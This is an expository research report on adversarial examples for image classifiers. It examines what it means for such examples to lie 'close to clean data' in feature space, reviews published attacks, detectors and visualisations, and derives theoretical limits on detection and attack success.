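# Adversarial examples close to clean data in feature space: stealth and attack success

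## What "close", "stealthy" and "successful" mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Shifting its pixel values by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record made a classifier change its label from "panda" to "gibbon", although the two pictures look the same to a person.

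Most of the research since then has dealt with images. Researchers design attacks, defences, or often both. The defences include detectors, which are programs that flag suspicious inputs. People who propose a new attack sometimes report that its adversarial examples lie close to clean data (inputs that nobody has altered) in the model's internal representation, and infer that the attack is both stealthier and more successful. That inference is hard to judge without first defining "close", "stealthy" and "successful", because researchers use each word in more than one sense.

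### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, starting from the pixel values. The penultimate layer, just before the output, produces a vector called the image's features, and feature space is the space of all such vectors. In the notation of *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), the features of an image $x$ are $f(x)$, and the output layer computes a score $w_c^\top f(x) + b_c$ for each class $c$. This score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest probability.

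The boundary between any two classes is therefore flat in feature space (a straight line if there are only two features). The label depends only on the features, so two images with identical features get the same label, however different they look.

Earlier layers also have feature spaces, and two inputs that are close in one layer may not be close in the next. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compared clean images with altered versions layer by layer, looking for jumps where the gap between them grew faster than it does under harmless transformations. On average across 12 combinations of dataset and model, 88% of the attacked pairs had at least one such jump, compared with 4% of the harmless pairs. An adversarial example can therefore stay close to its original through much of the network and still end up far from it. "Close in feature space" is incomplete without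 a named layer, so this report uses the penultimate layer unless it names another.

### How attackers find adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every network they studied. The search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss $L$ (its error on the correct label $y$) with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value makes the error worse, and then moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

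$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

Changing a single pixel has little effect, but in a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, shifts of size $\epsilon$ add up to a change of $\epsilon m n$ in the output. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method is designed for speed and does not look for the smallest change that would fool the model.

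Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats small steps of the same kind. After each step, the attacker pulls the image back inside the perturbation budget. This budget is the largest change to the input that the rules of the attack allow, usually a cap on the change to any one pixel. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, where they ran it from many random starting points within the budget.

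Neither method contains a term for distance in feature space. However, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) note in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* that an attacker can stop an iterative attack at the first step that flips the label or continue past the decision boundary, and that this choice affects where the example ends up in feature space.

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one who can at most send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. A black-box attacker can estimate gradients from many queries, or build the example on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one.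 Success against a model not used to build the example is called transfer.

Their white-box category also includes attackers who know the defences. In papers on detection, it helps to treat knowledge of the defences separately, since an attacker may have every weight of the classifier and still ignore the detector. A detector-unaware attack targets only the classifier, while a detector-aware attack, often called adaptive in the literature, also optimises against the detector.

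### Four distances

"Close to clean data" can mean at least four things:

- Distance to the original is how far the features of an adversarial example lie from those of the input it came from.
- Distance to the source class is how far they lie from clean data of the true class.
- Distance to the predicted class is how far they lie from clean data of the class that the model wrongly assigns.
- Distance to clean data as a whole is how far they lie from the nearest clean data of any class.

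A toy example shows how badly these can disagree. Suppose a network has two features and two classes. Clean cats cluster around (0, 0) and clean dogs around (6, 0). The network labels points to the left of the line $x = 3$ "cat" and points to the right "dog". An attacker starts from a cat at (1, 0) and produces four altered versions. To simplify the arithmetic, the centre of each cluster stands for all the clean data of its class.

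| Altered image | Label | To the original | To the cats (source class) | To the dogs | To clean data as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3.2, 0) | dog | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| B (6, 0.2) | dog | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C (1.3, 0) | cat | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| D (4, 5) | dog | 5.8 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

For A, B and D the dogs are the predicted class. C has no wrongly predicted class, because the attack failed.

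A is close and B is distant when measured by distance to the original. But B looks closer than A in a plot of the features, where it lies in the middle of the dogs. C is the only one of the four that fails, although it is the closest to its original and to its true class. D is the farthest in every column, and it succeeds. Success here depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds 3, which none of the distances measures.

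In real networks too, an attacked image moves away from one class as it approaches another. Feinman and colleagues ran an iterative attack on a few handwritten digits and tracked, at each step, how densely clean training data from each class surrounded the altered image in feature space. The density fell for the true class and rose for the wrong one, and the two curves usually crossed at about the step where the predicted label changed.

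A deployed detector has neither the original image nor its true label, so it cannot compute distance to the original or to the source class. It can measure closeness to the predicted class, which the density score of Feinman and colleagues uses, or to the nearest class, which the score of Lee and colleagues uses. Neither detector has access to the distance to the original that an attack paper may report. A small distance may still be informative, because a tiny move leaves most statistics roughly unchanged, but the paper needs a further argument to show that the example is hard to detect.

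### Ways of measuring them

Each of the four distances also needs a ruler, and the choice can reverse a ranking.

Euclidean distance, which the table uses, is the length of the straight line between two points. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, so it ignores their lengths. In the toy case, A lies in the same direction from the origin as the dogs' centre, so their cosine distance is 0 although their Euclidean distance is 2.8. C also has a cosine distance of 0 from the dogs' centre, but the model still labels it a cat.

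Mahalanobis distance takes into account how widely a class spreads in each direction. For a class with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ it is

$$\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu)}.$$

If both clusters have a standard deviation of 2 along the first feature and 0.1 along the second, then A is 2.8/2 = 1.4 standard deviations from the dogs and B is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so A is now closer. Lee and colleagues use the square of this distance, with one covariance matrix for all classes.

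Other measures use individual clean points instead of a class average. Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest stored clean point, or the mean distance to the $k$ closest. Kernel density sums a contribution from every clean point $x_i$, typically $\exp(-\|f(x)-f(x_i)\|^2/\sigma^2)$, which shrinks with distance at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$. Unlike the other measures, kernel density is higher when the input is closer to the clean data.

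Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is not really a distance. It measures how fast neighbours accumulate as one looks further out from a point. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius takes in four times as many neighbours, which gives a dimension of 2; in a solid block it takes in eight times as many, which gives 3. With $r_i$ the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbour, the usual estimate is

$$-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

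In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) constructed a pair of points, one normal and one adversarial, with the same number of nearby neighbours, the same mean neighbour distance (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92). By these three measures, the adversarial point was as close to clean data as the normal one, but its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) still set it apart, at 4.36 compared with 1.53 for the normal point.

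Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two whole sets of data. Given a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two inputs are, its square is

$$\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x, x'$ come from one set and $y, y'$ from the other: average similarity within the sets minus average similarity across them. A small value means that the sets resemble each other as sets. It gives no verdict on any single image, and it depends on the kernel. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, found that a test with a plain Gaussian kernel missed the difference between clean and adversarial images, and they built a kernel on the classifier's own features to expose it.

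### Stealthy to whom?

Some definitions of an adversarial example include stealth. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) require it to resemble a valid input to a human. Few attack papers had checked whether published attacks meet that condition when Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Hide and Seek*. They implemented 20 attacks, half of them adversarial perturbations and half backdoors (which plant a hidden trigger in the model), and collected more than 1,500 questionnaire responses. Most of the attacks were not stealthy to human eyes.

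Stealth to an automatic detector is separate from stealth to people. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia et al., 2025) used four black-box attacks, all with the same perturbation budget, to make cat images classify as dogs, and trained a detector for each attack on the images' frequency spectra. SimBA did fairly well against its detector but poorly with human judges, while a variant, SimBA-DCT, did well with the judges but worse against its detector.

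Closeness in feature space doesn't directly measure whether people will notice an attack, since people look at pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial examples as evidence that features don't track what people notice, because two images that no one can tell apart can belong to entirely different classes in the network's representation.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, counting only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack), which is harder. Some papers instead divide by all test images, including those that the model misclassified before the attack.

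A detector gives each input a score and flags those above a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags, which is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake. To avoid choosing a threshold, many papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *RAID* (2020) describes this as the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the experiment by Panebianco and colleagues, the AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.96 across the four attacks. However, an AUROC may not show how well a detector works at a useful threshold. For SimBA-DCT, the AUROC was a moderate 0.73, but the detector flagged 47% of the attack's images with no false positives.

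*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) counts an attack as successful in deployment only if the classifier mislabels the input and a detector does not flag it. The undetected success rate is the share of attacked inputs that meet both conditions. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) computes it as the success rate times the share of successes that the detector misses. If an attack succeeds 95% of the time and the detector catches 90% of the successes, its undetected success rate is 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5%. If another attack succeeds only 70% of the time but the detector catches 20% of its successes, the rate is 0.70 × 0.80, or 56%, almost six times as high.

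The multiplication works only if the detection rate is calculated over successful attempts alone. A failed attempt like C in the toy case may well go unflagged. This does no harm, but it counts as a miss in a detection rate calculated over all attempts.

*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) reports both the success rate and the undetected success rate for real attacks. One of its detectors reconstructs the image from the penultimate-layer features and flags it if the reconstruction is poor, with the threshold set so that 5% of clean images are flagged. On handwritten digits, untargeted PGD fooled the classifier 100% of the time, and so did the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The undetected success rates were 0% for PGD and 63% for Carlini-Wagner.

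## What plots of feature space show, and the rival explanations

*Adversarial Attack Against Images Classification based on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Yang, 2024) introduces a new attack on image classifiers and ends its experiments with a two-dimensional plot of clean and adversarial images, each shown as a point. Yang writes that the new attack's examples "may be situated in closer proximity to the normal samples", and in the same sentence takes this as a sign of "a higher attack success rate and concealment".

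### One plot of handwritten digits

The attack builds on a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Yang uses this setup to find perturbations that fool a classifier while the image still looks natural. An extra term penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels to hide the noise. The target classifier is a small convolutional network for MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. The attack takes ten steps of size 0.01 within a perturbation budget of 0.1. Yang compares it with FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, much as PGD does.

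Only the plot supports the claim about closeness. Yang attributes it to principal component analysis (PCA) in the text but to t-SNE in the caption, and the two methods have different limitations. Yang may have applied PCA before t-SNE, as is common, but does not describe doing so. Yang also does not name the layer that supplied the features or give any distances. The phrase "normal samples" would fit any of the four distances. Yang did not test concealment with either a detector or human judges.

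Yang did measure attack success, but the results conflict. Accuracy under attack and attack success rate are both calculated from the number of images the classifier still labels correctly. If it labels 98% of clean digits correctly and 90% of the attacked ones, the attack succeeded on about 8% of the digits it could have flipped (1 − 90/98). So for untargeted attacks on the same images, the attack that lowers accuracy most must have the highest success rate. But in Yang's results, accuracy falls quickly under BIM as the budget grows, falls less quickly under FGSM, and stays fairly stable under the new attack, while a separate chart gives the new attack the highest success rate. A heat map of robustness scores agrees with the accuracy curves, with the classifier more robust under the new attack than under FGSM or BIM at every strength. Yang counts this in the method's favour, but greater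 classifier robustness is a bad result for an attack.

The charts may come from different settings. But if the accuracy curves are right, the new examples might lie near clean digits simply because the classifier still labels many of them correctly. Image C, the one failed attack in the toy example, was such a case.

### Other authors, other readings

Other researchers also read success or stealth off such plots, but not in the same direction.

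Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, want their examples to lie far from clean images. Their attack pushes an image away from the distribution of its own class, on the theory that no model handles such inputs well. They plotted clean and attacked images with t-SNE, using features from a network not used to build the attack, and they write that "Further distance indicates better performance for the untargeted attack." Of the three attacks they plotted, theirs separated most clearly from the clean images and also transferred best. They also scored the images with a method for detecting inputs unlike the training data, and by that measure their examples resembled the training data less than PGD's did. In this case, the more successful attack was probably also easier to detect, at least for that kind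 of detector.

*Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (Zhang, 2020) treats closeness to benign data in feature space as a sign of a successful attack. Zhang used five black-box methods to attack three classifiers that sort network traffic records into benign and malicious. The methods could change 22 properties of a malicious record, mostly related to timing, by up to 20% each. A t-SNE plot of the last hidden layer showed 10,000 benign records, 10,000 adversarial records and the original malicious records. The originals lay well apart from the benign cluster, and the adversarial versions had moved towards it. The adversarial records that the network classified as benign with the most confidence generally lay closest to the cluster.

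This is better evidence than Yang's, because Zhang compares each example's position with its outcome. But some of the agreement between position and confidence is expected, because the network computes its confidence from the layer that the map shows. Attack success and concealment are also the same thing here, because the classifier under attack is the detector. Zhang later retrained the networks on a separate batch of adversarial examples. Some of the original examples then moved away from the benign cluster, and between 38% and 53% of them still got past the individual networks.

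In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) detect adversarial inputs with a second neural network that takes in the activations of the classifier's fully connected layers. Before training this detector, they plotted those activations for MNIST digits under five attacks. In the PCA plots, examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack overlapped with clean data more than the others did, so the researchers expected them to be harder to detect.

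The researchers then trained the detectors, so that expectation can be checked. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are right; 1 is perfect. For the classifier in the plots, a detector trained on Carlini-Wagner examples scored 0.977 on that attack, while the detectors for the other four attacks scored between 0.981 and 0.991 on theirs. The order matched the plot, but the difference was tiny. The gap was larger in the average across detectors, most of which had trained on other attacks, with a score of 0.770 for Carlini-Wagner and at least 0.940 for the rest. Overlap in the plot was therefore a sign that detectors would struggle with an attack they had not trained on, but it made little difference once a detector had trained on the attack, even though the detector used the same activations as the plot.

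All the adversarial examples in that comparison had fooled the classifier. Bui, Le and colleagues (2020) also plotted failed attacks in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness*. Their MNIST classifier had gone through adversarial training, meaning it had learned from adversarial examples with their correct labels. On a t-SNE map of the features after the last convolutional layer, the failed attacks were mixed in with the clean data, so on this network an adversarial example could be close to clean data because the attack had failed.

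They then trained a second network with two extra terms in its loss. The first pulls the features of an adversarial example towards those of its original. The second pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. On the new map, failed attacks lay apart from the clean data, just as successful ones did. This is odd because the first term rewards a small distance to the original. t-SNE may have caused the separation, since it can turn a slight but consistent shift into a separate cluster. Measuring distances in the full feature space would test this.

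Much of the disagreement between these authors disappears once we specify which distance each one means. Zhu and colleagues want adversarial examples to be far from the source class, while Zhang wants them close to the predicted class, which in that setting is the benign one. A single example can satisfy both, as image B does in the toy case by lying away from the cats and among the dogs. Sperl and colleagues compare adversarial examples with clean data as a whole, and the failed attacks of Bui and colleagues presumably stayed near their own originals. Yang's sentence could refer to any of these distances, so it can't support a prediction about attack success.

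### What PCA and t-SNE throw away

PCA finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. For a plot, it keeps the two strongest and drops the rest. If $\bar f$ is the average feature vector and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two directions, an image appears at

$$\left(v_1^\top (f(x)-\bar f),\; v_2^\top (f(x)-\bar f)\right).$$

A penultimate layer often has hundreds of features, so the plot leaves out most of the space. It doesn't show differences along the dropped directions, even if they are very large compared with the differences among clean examples.

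Suppose a network has three features, in which clean data have standard deviations of 5, 3 and 0.1, and an attack raises only the third feature, by 1. The attack moves every example ten standard deviations along that feature, so a detector based on Mahalanobis distance would catch them all. But a two-dimensional PCA plot shows only the first two features, so the adversarial examples land exactly on top of the clean ones. Including the adversarial examples when fitting PCA doesn't help. With equal numbers of each, the variance of the third feature rises from 0.01 to 0.26, still far below the second feature's variance of 9.

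The same plot doesn't show whether an attack succeeds, because PCA ignores the weights in the output layer. If the network gives the third feature a large weight, it can assign different labels to two points that coincide in the plot.

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) works from neighbourhoods. It first converts distances in feature space into similarities. For points with features $f_i$ and $f_j$,

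$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|f_i-f_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|f_i-f_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point, so that each point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity. Averaging the two directions and rescaling gives one similarity $p_{ij}$ for each pair. On the page, where the points have positions $y_i$, the similarity $q_{ij}$ is proportional to $1/(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)$. The algorithm then moves the points around to make

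$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

as small as possible. The penalty is heavy for tearing close neighbours apart and light for getting long distances wrong.

A t-SNE map shows fairly well which points are neighbours, but it is poor at showing how far apart clusters are or how dense each one is. Because $\sigma_i$ widens in sparse regions, a thin scatter of adversarial examples can look as compact as a dense clean cluster. The layout also depends on the perplexity and the points' starting positions. In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024) report a perplexity of 50, 1,500 iterations and a starting layout from PCA, while Yang reports no settings.

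The data used to learn a map also affect what it shows. Ordinary t-SNE only arranges the points it starts with, so placing new ones requires learning a mapping from features to positions on the page. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio (2019) learned two such mappings on MNIST. The one learned from clean digits alone could not separate adversarial examples from clean ones, but the one learned from a mixture of both separated them.

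This is probably because a mapping fitted to clean digits only has to keep clean neighbours together. It can discard any direction in which clean digits hardly differ, and if the adversarial examples differ from them in just that direction, they land on the clean clusters. A plot made this way will show the two close together whether or not they are close in the full space. Including adversarial examples in the fit makes the mapping reflect the difference, though it may then exaggerate a small one.

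The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of method. Valentim and colleagues attacked two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and cut the accuracy of both to nearly zero. For each layer they then made a t-SNE map and counted how many attacked images overlapped with their originals. They counted an overlap when the attacked image was closer to its original than the original was to the nearest clean image of another class.

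In the early layers almost every pair overlapped. In the last layers almost none did, and the attacked images had joined clusters of images from other classes. Overlap did not always decline steadily. In one network, when the change to each pixel was capped, it fell sharply at a middle layer, recovered almost completely, and then fell to zero. The examples were the same at every layer, and nearly all of them succeeded. Someone who plotted only an early layer could therefore report a highly successful attack whose examples stay close to their originals, while someone who plotted only the last layer could report that the same examples end up far away. Valentim and colleagues interpret overlap differently, as a sign that a layer is robust.

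### Failure, imitation and real change

If an attack's examples appear close to clean data, the reason may be that the attack is weak. A small perturbation leaves the features near the original and near the source class, and often doesn't change the label. If so, closeness should go with a low success rate. Detectors will rarely flag the examples, but the undetected success rate will also be low. Removing the failed attempts should also reduce the closeness to the source class. Yang's accuracy curves and the failed attacks of Bui and colleagues fit this pattern.

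An adversarial example can also be close to clean data because it imitates another class. The attack moves its features out of the source class and deep into the target class's cluster. The success rate should then be high, and detectors that measure distance to the predicted class or to the nearest class should struggle, since the example resembles a typical member of the wrong class. Its distance to the original, however, should be large. Zhang's adversarial records and the final-layer maps of Valentim and colleagues both look like this. But an untargeted attack can also change the label by moving the features just over the boundary, like image A, or into an empty region, like image D.

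Calling an adversarial example an imitation of another class assumes that the model's label is wrong, but sometimes the attacker has changed the image so much that the new label is right. The targeted version of the attack by Zhu and colleagues pulls an image towards the target class. They illustrate it with a tree frog that acquires recognisable features of corn, using twice their normal perturbation budget to make the change visible. If people also see corn, then the label "corn" is not an error, and the image's features lie near those of clean corn because the image now looks like corn.

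Large perturbation budgets make this a real worry on MNIST. Bui and colleagues used budgets of up to 0.7 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.5 upwards an attacker can erase the digit by turning every pixel the same grey. On this explanation, the reported success rate is high but partly spurious, and a detector finds little wrong with an image that has become a good example of another class. Human judges would notice the change and agree with the model's label.

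### Predictive but fragile features

The image may also have gained something that clean images of the predicted class have, even though it looks unchanged to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that much of the vulnerability of image classifiers comes from patterns that are highly predictive but brittle. For example, a faint texture might occur in most photographs of cats but few of dogs. A model trained for accuracy will use it, although nobody can see it and a tiny perturbation can add or remove it.

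Their "feature" is broader than a coordinate of the penultimate layer. As Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, summarises it, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes and labels $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates strongly with the label. Its robust usefulness is what remains of that correlation when an attacker does the worst possible thing within the budget:

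$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\right].$$

A non-robust feature is one that is useful on clean data but loses its usefulness under attack.

To show that such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues gave each clean training image a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier predict a different class, then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, because a picture that plainly shows a dog might be labelled "cat". The team trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels. If the perturbations had been meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

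Instead, the new network did far better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy and ordinary training gave about 95%, it reached about 63% when the researchers picked the wrong labels at random. It reached about 44% in a stricter version, where every image of a given class received the same wrong label.

The stricter version addresses an objection in *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several published replies. A perturbation towards "cat" might add a trace of visible, robust cat features as well as fragile ones. With random labels, the original content of the image doesn't predict its new label, so a network could learn from even a weak trace. With fixed wrong labels, the original content strongly predicts the new label, but a network that learns "dogs are cats" will do badly on the clean test. Ilyas and colleagues therefore argue that this version controls for the leak.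 That seems right, although it doesn't show that fragile features explain every adversarial example.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one particular classifier and contain nothing that another network could learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which come from blind spots in one particular set of weights. The sensible question is therefore how many of each kind a given attack produces.

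The two kinds should differ in how close they land to clean data. If the perturbation adds a pattern that clean cats really have, the network's features should move towards those of clean cats. The attack should then succeed, often on other networks that have learned the same pattern, and a detector that uses distances in the same feature space should have trouble catching it. A bug can change the label just as well, but there is no reason to expect the resulting features to be near clean data of any class. These predictions are inferred from the argument, because the relabelling experiment measured accuracy, not distance. An attack might also add so much of a fragile pattern that the features overshoot the clean cluster and look abnormal.

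### Closeness by design or by selection

An attacker may also have asked for closeness. In place of the classifier's loss alone, the attack can maximise

$$L(x',y) - \lambda\, d(x'),$$

where $d$ is one of the four distances and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. (Feature adversaries, which copy the features of some other image, are an extreme case.) A small distance is then part of the recipe and not a discovery about successful attacks. A detector that uses the same distance should miss more of the examples, while one that looks at something else might not.

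There is no general reason why staying close to clean data in feature space should make an attack more successful. Within a fixed budget, a limit on distance only removes options, so it cannot raise the highest loss that a perfect optimiser could reach on the model under attack. An extra term might help a real, imperfect optimiser that gets stuck, but this would have to be shown by experiment. Yang's attack has a similar term, since the discriminator in a GAN rewards resemblance to real images. The discriminator acts on the images rather than the classifier's features, so it could increase or decrease closeness in feature space.

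The remaining explanations concern the plot, not the attack. The projection, the layer or the distance measure may create the closeness, as in the PCA example above. If so, the closeness should vanish, or at least change considerably, when someone switches to another layer or measures distances in the full space. This explanation has no implications for whether the attack succeeds or is detected.

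Researchers also choose which examples to plot. Bui and colleagues show only successful attacks in their main text and put the failures in a supplement. Valentim and colleagues show only the pairs that don't overlap for two intermediate layers. Both groups state this openly, and both choices serve a purpose, but someone who saw only those plots would get a skewed impression of the full set of examples.

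Leaving out failures can mislead in a comparison of two attacks, though it is good practice for many purposes. In the toy network, where everything to the left of 3 is a cat, a weak attack that can shift the first feature by 0.5 will flip only the cats that already lie beyond 2.5, so all its successes will be within 0.5 of their originals. A strong attack that can shift the feature by 3 will flip nearly every cat on the right-hand side of the cluster, including some that have to move a long way. In a plot of successes alone, the weak attack looks closer to clean data, and readers can't see that it rarely works. A fair comparison would use the same starting images for both attacks and mark the failures.

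Yang's plot is compatible with most of these explanations, and they can occur together. For example, an attack may fail on half the images, imitate the predicted class on the other half, and appear in a projection that hides the difference. But each explanation on its own leads to a different prediction, as the table shows. "Detection" means detection by automatic detectors, except where the table mentions people.

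| Why the examples look close | Which distance is small | Predicted success | Predicted detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack was weak or failed | To the original and the source class | Low | Few examples flagged, but few undetected successes either |
| The example imitates the predicted class | To the predicted class | High | Low for detectors that measure distance to the predicted or nearest class; other detectors may still work |
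| The input really changed meaning | To the predicted class | High as reported, but partly spurious because the new label is right | Low for detectors; people notice the change |
| The attack uses predictive but fragile features | To the predicted class | High, often on other models too | Low for detectors that use the same feature space, unless the features overshoot |
| The attacker optimised for closeness | Whichever one the attacker chose | No general reason for a gain at the same budget | Low for a detector that uses the same distance; uncertain for others |
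| The projection, layer or metric creates it | Only the one in the plot | No prediction | No prediction |
| The plot shows only some examples | Depends on the selection | No prediction for the full set | No prediction for the full set |

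## What theory says about closeness, detection and success

Several of these predictions follow from how a classifier computes its label and from what any detector can do with the data it receives, so they don't require experiments.

### How far the features have to move

Suppose a network labels an image $y$ and an attacker wants the label $t$. The margin is the amount by which the score of $y$ exceeds the score of $t$:

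$$m = (w_y^\top f(x) + b_y) - (w_t^\top f(x) + b_t).$$

If the attack moves the features by a vector $\delta$, the margin becomes $m - (w_t - w_y)^\top \delta$. The label can change to $t$ only if this falls to zero or below, which requires $(w_t - w_y)^\top \delta \ge m$. A dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{m}{\|w_y - w_t\|}.$$

If the margin is 4 and $w_t - w_y$ has a norm of 2, the features must move by at least 2 to reach the boundary. A move of exactly 2 is enough only in the direction of $w_t - w_y$.

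Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) derived this formula for linear classifiers in *DeepFool* and based an attack on it. For an untargeted attack, they compute the ratio for every wrong class and take the smallest. The nearest class may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, a class that trails by 3 with a norm of 1 is 3 away, while a class that trails by 4 with a norm of 2 is only 2 away. A deep network is not linear in the pixels, so their attack approximates it with a linear classifier, takes a step and repeats. The formula is exact from the penultimate layer onwards because the output layer is linear.

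A successful adversarial example must therefore be at least a certain distance from the original in feature space. The cat at (1, 0) in the toy example is 2 away from the boundary. Image A moved by 2.2 and succeeded, while C moved by 0.3 and could not reach the boundary. Limiting how far features may move also limits the success rate. If four images need moves of 1, 2, 3 and 4, an attack that never moves the features by more than 2.5 can flip at most two of them.

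The distance to the predicted class has no such minimum. An altered cat can have exactly the features of a clean dog, and the network will then label it "dog". The original cat is 5 away from the dogs' centre, so an example's distances to the original and to that centre must add up to at least 5. These distances are 2.2 and 2.8 for A, and 5.0 and 0.2 for B. An example can be close to both only if the original was already near that centre.

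The minimum applies to Euclidean distance. Cosine distance has no equivalent in a network with bias terms, where points in the same direction can get different labels, as in the toy example. The scale of Euclidean distances is arbitrary, however. Multiplying every feature by ten and dividing the output weights by ten keeps all labels the same but makes every distance ten times larger. To compare attacks across networks, it makes more sense to divide each displacement by the minimum for that image, which gives 1.1 for A.

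### What any detector can achieve

A detector splits the possible feature vectors into a region that triggers an alarm and a region that doesn't. The false-positive rate and the detection rate are then the shares of clean and adversarial examples that land in the alarm region. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) gives the standard definition of the total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference in probability between them over all regions $A$:

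$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The total variation between clean and adversarial features is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any one region of feature space. Any detector's alarm region is one such region, so its detection rate minus its false-positive rate is at most the total variation. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses the same inequality to bound the success of attacks on privacy.

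If the total variation is 0.10, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate can catch at most 15% of the adversarial examples. Averaging this limit over all false-positive rates gives a maximum AUROC of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}^2$, or 0.595 here. Training the detector on more data won't raise these limits. If the attack succeeds 95% of the time and the total variation is 0.10 for the successful examples alone, the undetected success rate at 5% false positives is at least 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%.

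In practice, nobody knows the total variation between two distributions of points with hundreds of features. A detector that catches 60% of adversarial examples at a 5% false positive rate proves that the total variation is at least 0.55, but a detector that fails does not prove that it is small, since a better detector may exist.

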